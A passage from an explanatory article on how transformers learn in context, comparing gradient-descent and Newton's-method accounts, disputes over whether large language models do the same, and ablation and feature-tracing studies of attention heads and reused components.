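Each further step removes 70 percent of the remaining error, so the next estimates are 1.82 and 1.946.

The transformers were trained only to predict sequences, but they could also use this procedure on regression examples in the prompt. This is strong evidence of unintended learning to learn. It also answers part of the critics' complaint about mesa-optimization, because the researchers identified a mechanism rather than only inferring one from behavior. However, the inner objective is only to fit the data in the sequence, and the transformer does not search through possible actions to reach a goal.

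Later work disputes which procedure such networks learn. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found that transformers improved from layer to layer more like Newton's method, which uses information about the curvature of the error. In the slope example, an iterative version of Newton's method squares the remaining share of the error at each step:

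| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.400 | 1.400 |
| 2 | 1.820 | 1.820 |
| 3 | 1.946 | 1.984 |
| 4 | 1.984 | 2.000 |

The two methods agree closely at first, so a researcher who looked only at a shallow network could easily confuse them. The strict criterion doesn't depend on which one the network uses, since both would be learning procedures acquired in training.

There is a more serious dispute over whether large language models do anything similar. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the earlier experiments used models trained specifically on in-context learning problems, and hand-built weights unlike those in real language models. They also point out that the sum in the equation above is the same in any order, but a language model's answer can change when the examples in its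 prompt are reordered. In tests on LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, examples in the prompt and actual gradient descent changed the model's outputs in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

### From small networks to language models

Methods that work on small networks are hard to apply to large ones. Driscoll and colleagues gave their network a separate input for each task and kept the inputs constant within each period, which allowed them to look for fixed points. A language model has no such list of tasks, and its input changes with every word.

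Groups of units may also be the wrong thing to remove. Even in the small networks, Driscoll and colleagues found that clusters of units carried out the motifs when they restricted the units' activity to positive values. In a large model, one unit often takes part in many unrelated computations, so removing it can damage several otherwise unrelated abilities. Other parts of the model may also compensate for the loss, making an important unit look unimportant.

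Removing components has still produced useful results in language models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two kinds of attention head in 12 models. *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it, while *function vector heads* produce a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. Removing function vector heads impaired learning from a few examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many of the function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

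This result could reflect either recognition or learning, since a representation of the task might select a stored ability or contain something the model has just learned. Yang, Cho and Inoue provide more direct evidence by locating separate heads for recognizing tasks and for learning them.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have also found reused parts in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They traced the model's computations through *features*, patterns of activity that a simpler replacement model helps to isolate, and found that it used the same features for addition in very different contexts. This is component reuse within a finished model, but it does not show that the features made later tasks faster to learn. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter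 of the prompts they tried.

Inspecting the price-list agent this way becomes worthwhile if the company fine-tunes the model between jobs. The company could save the weights before and after fine-tuning, find the parts that changed most, and restore their old values one group at a time. It could then have each restored version learn an unfamiliar supplier's list. Comparing the learning curves could suggest which changes added components and which changed the learning procedure.
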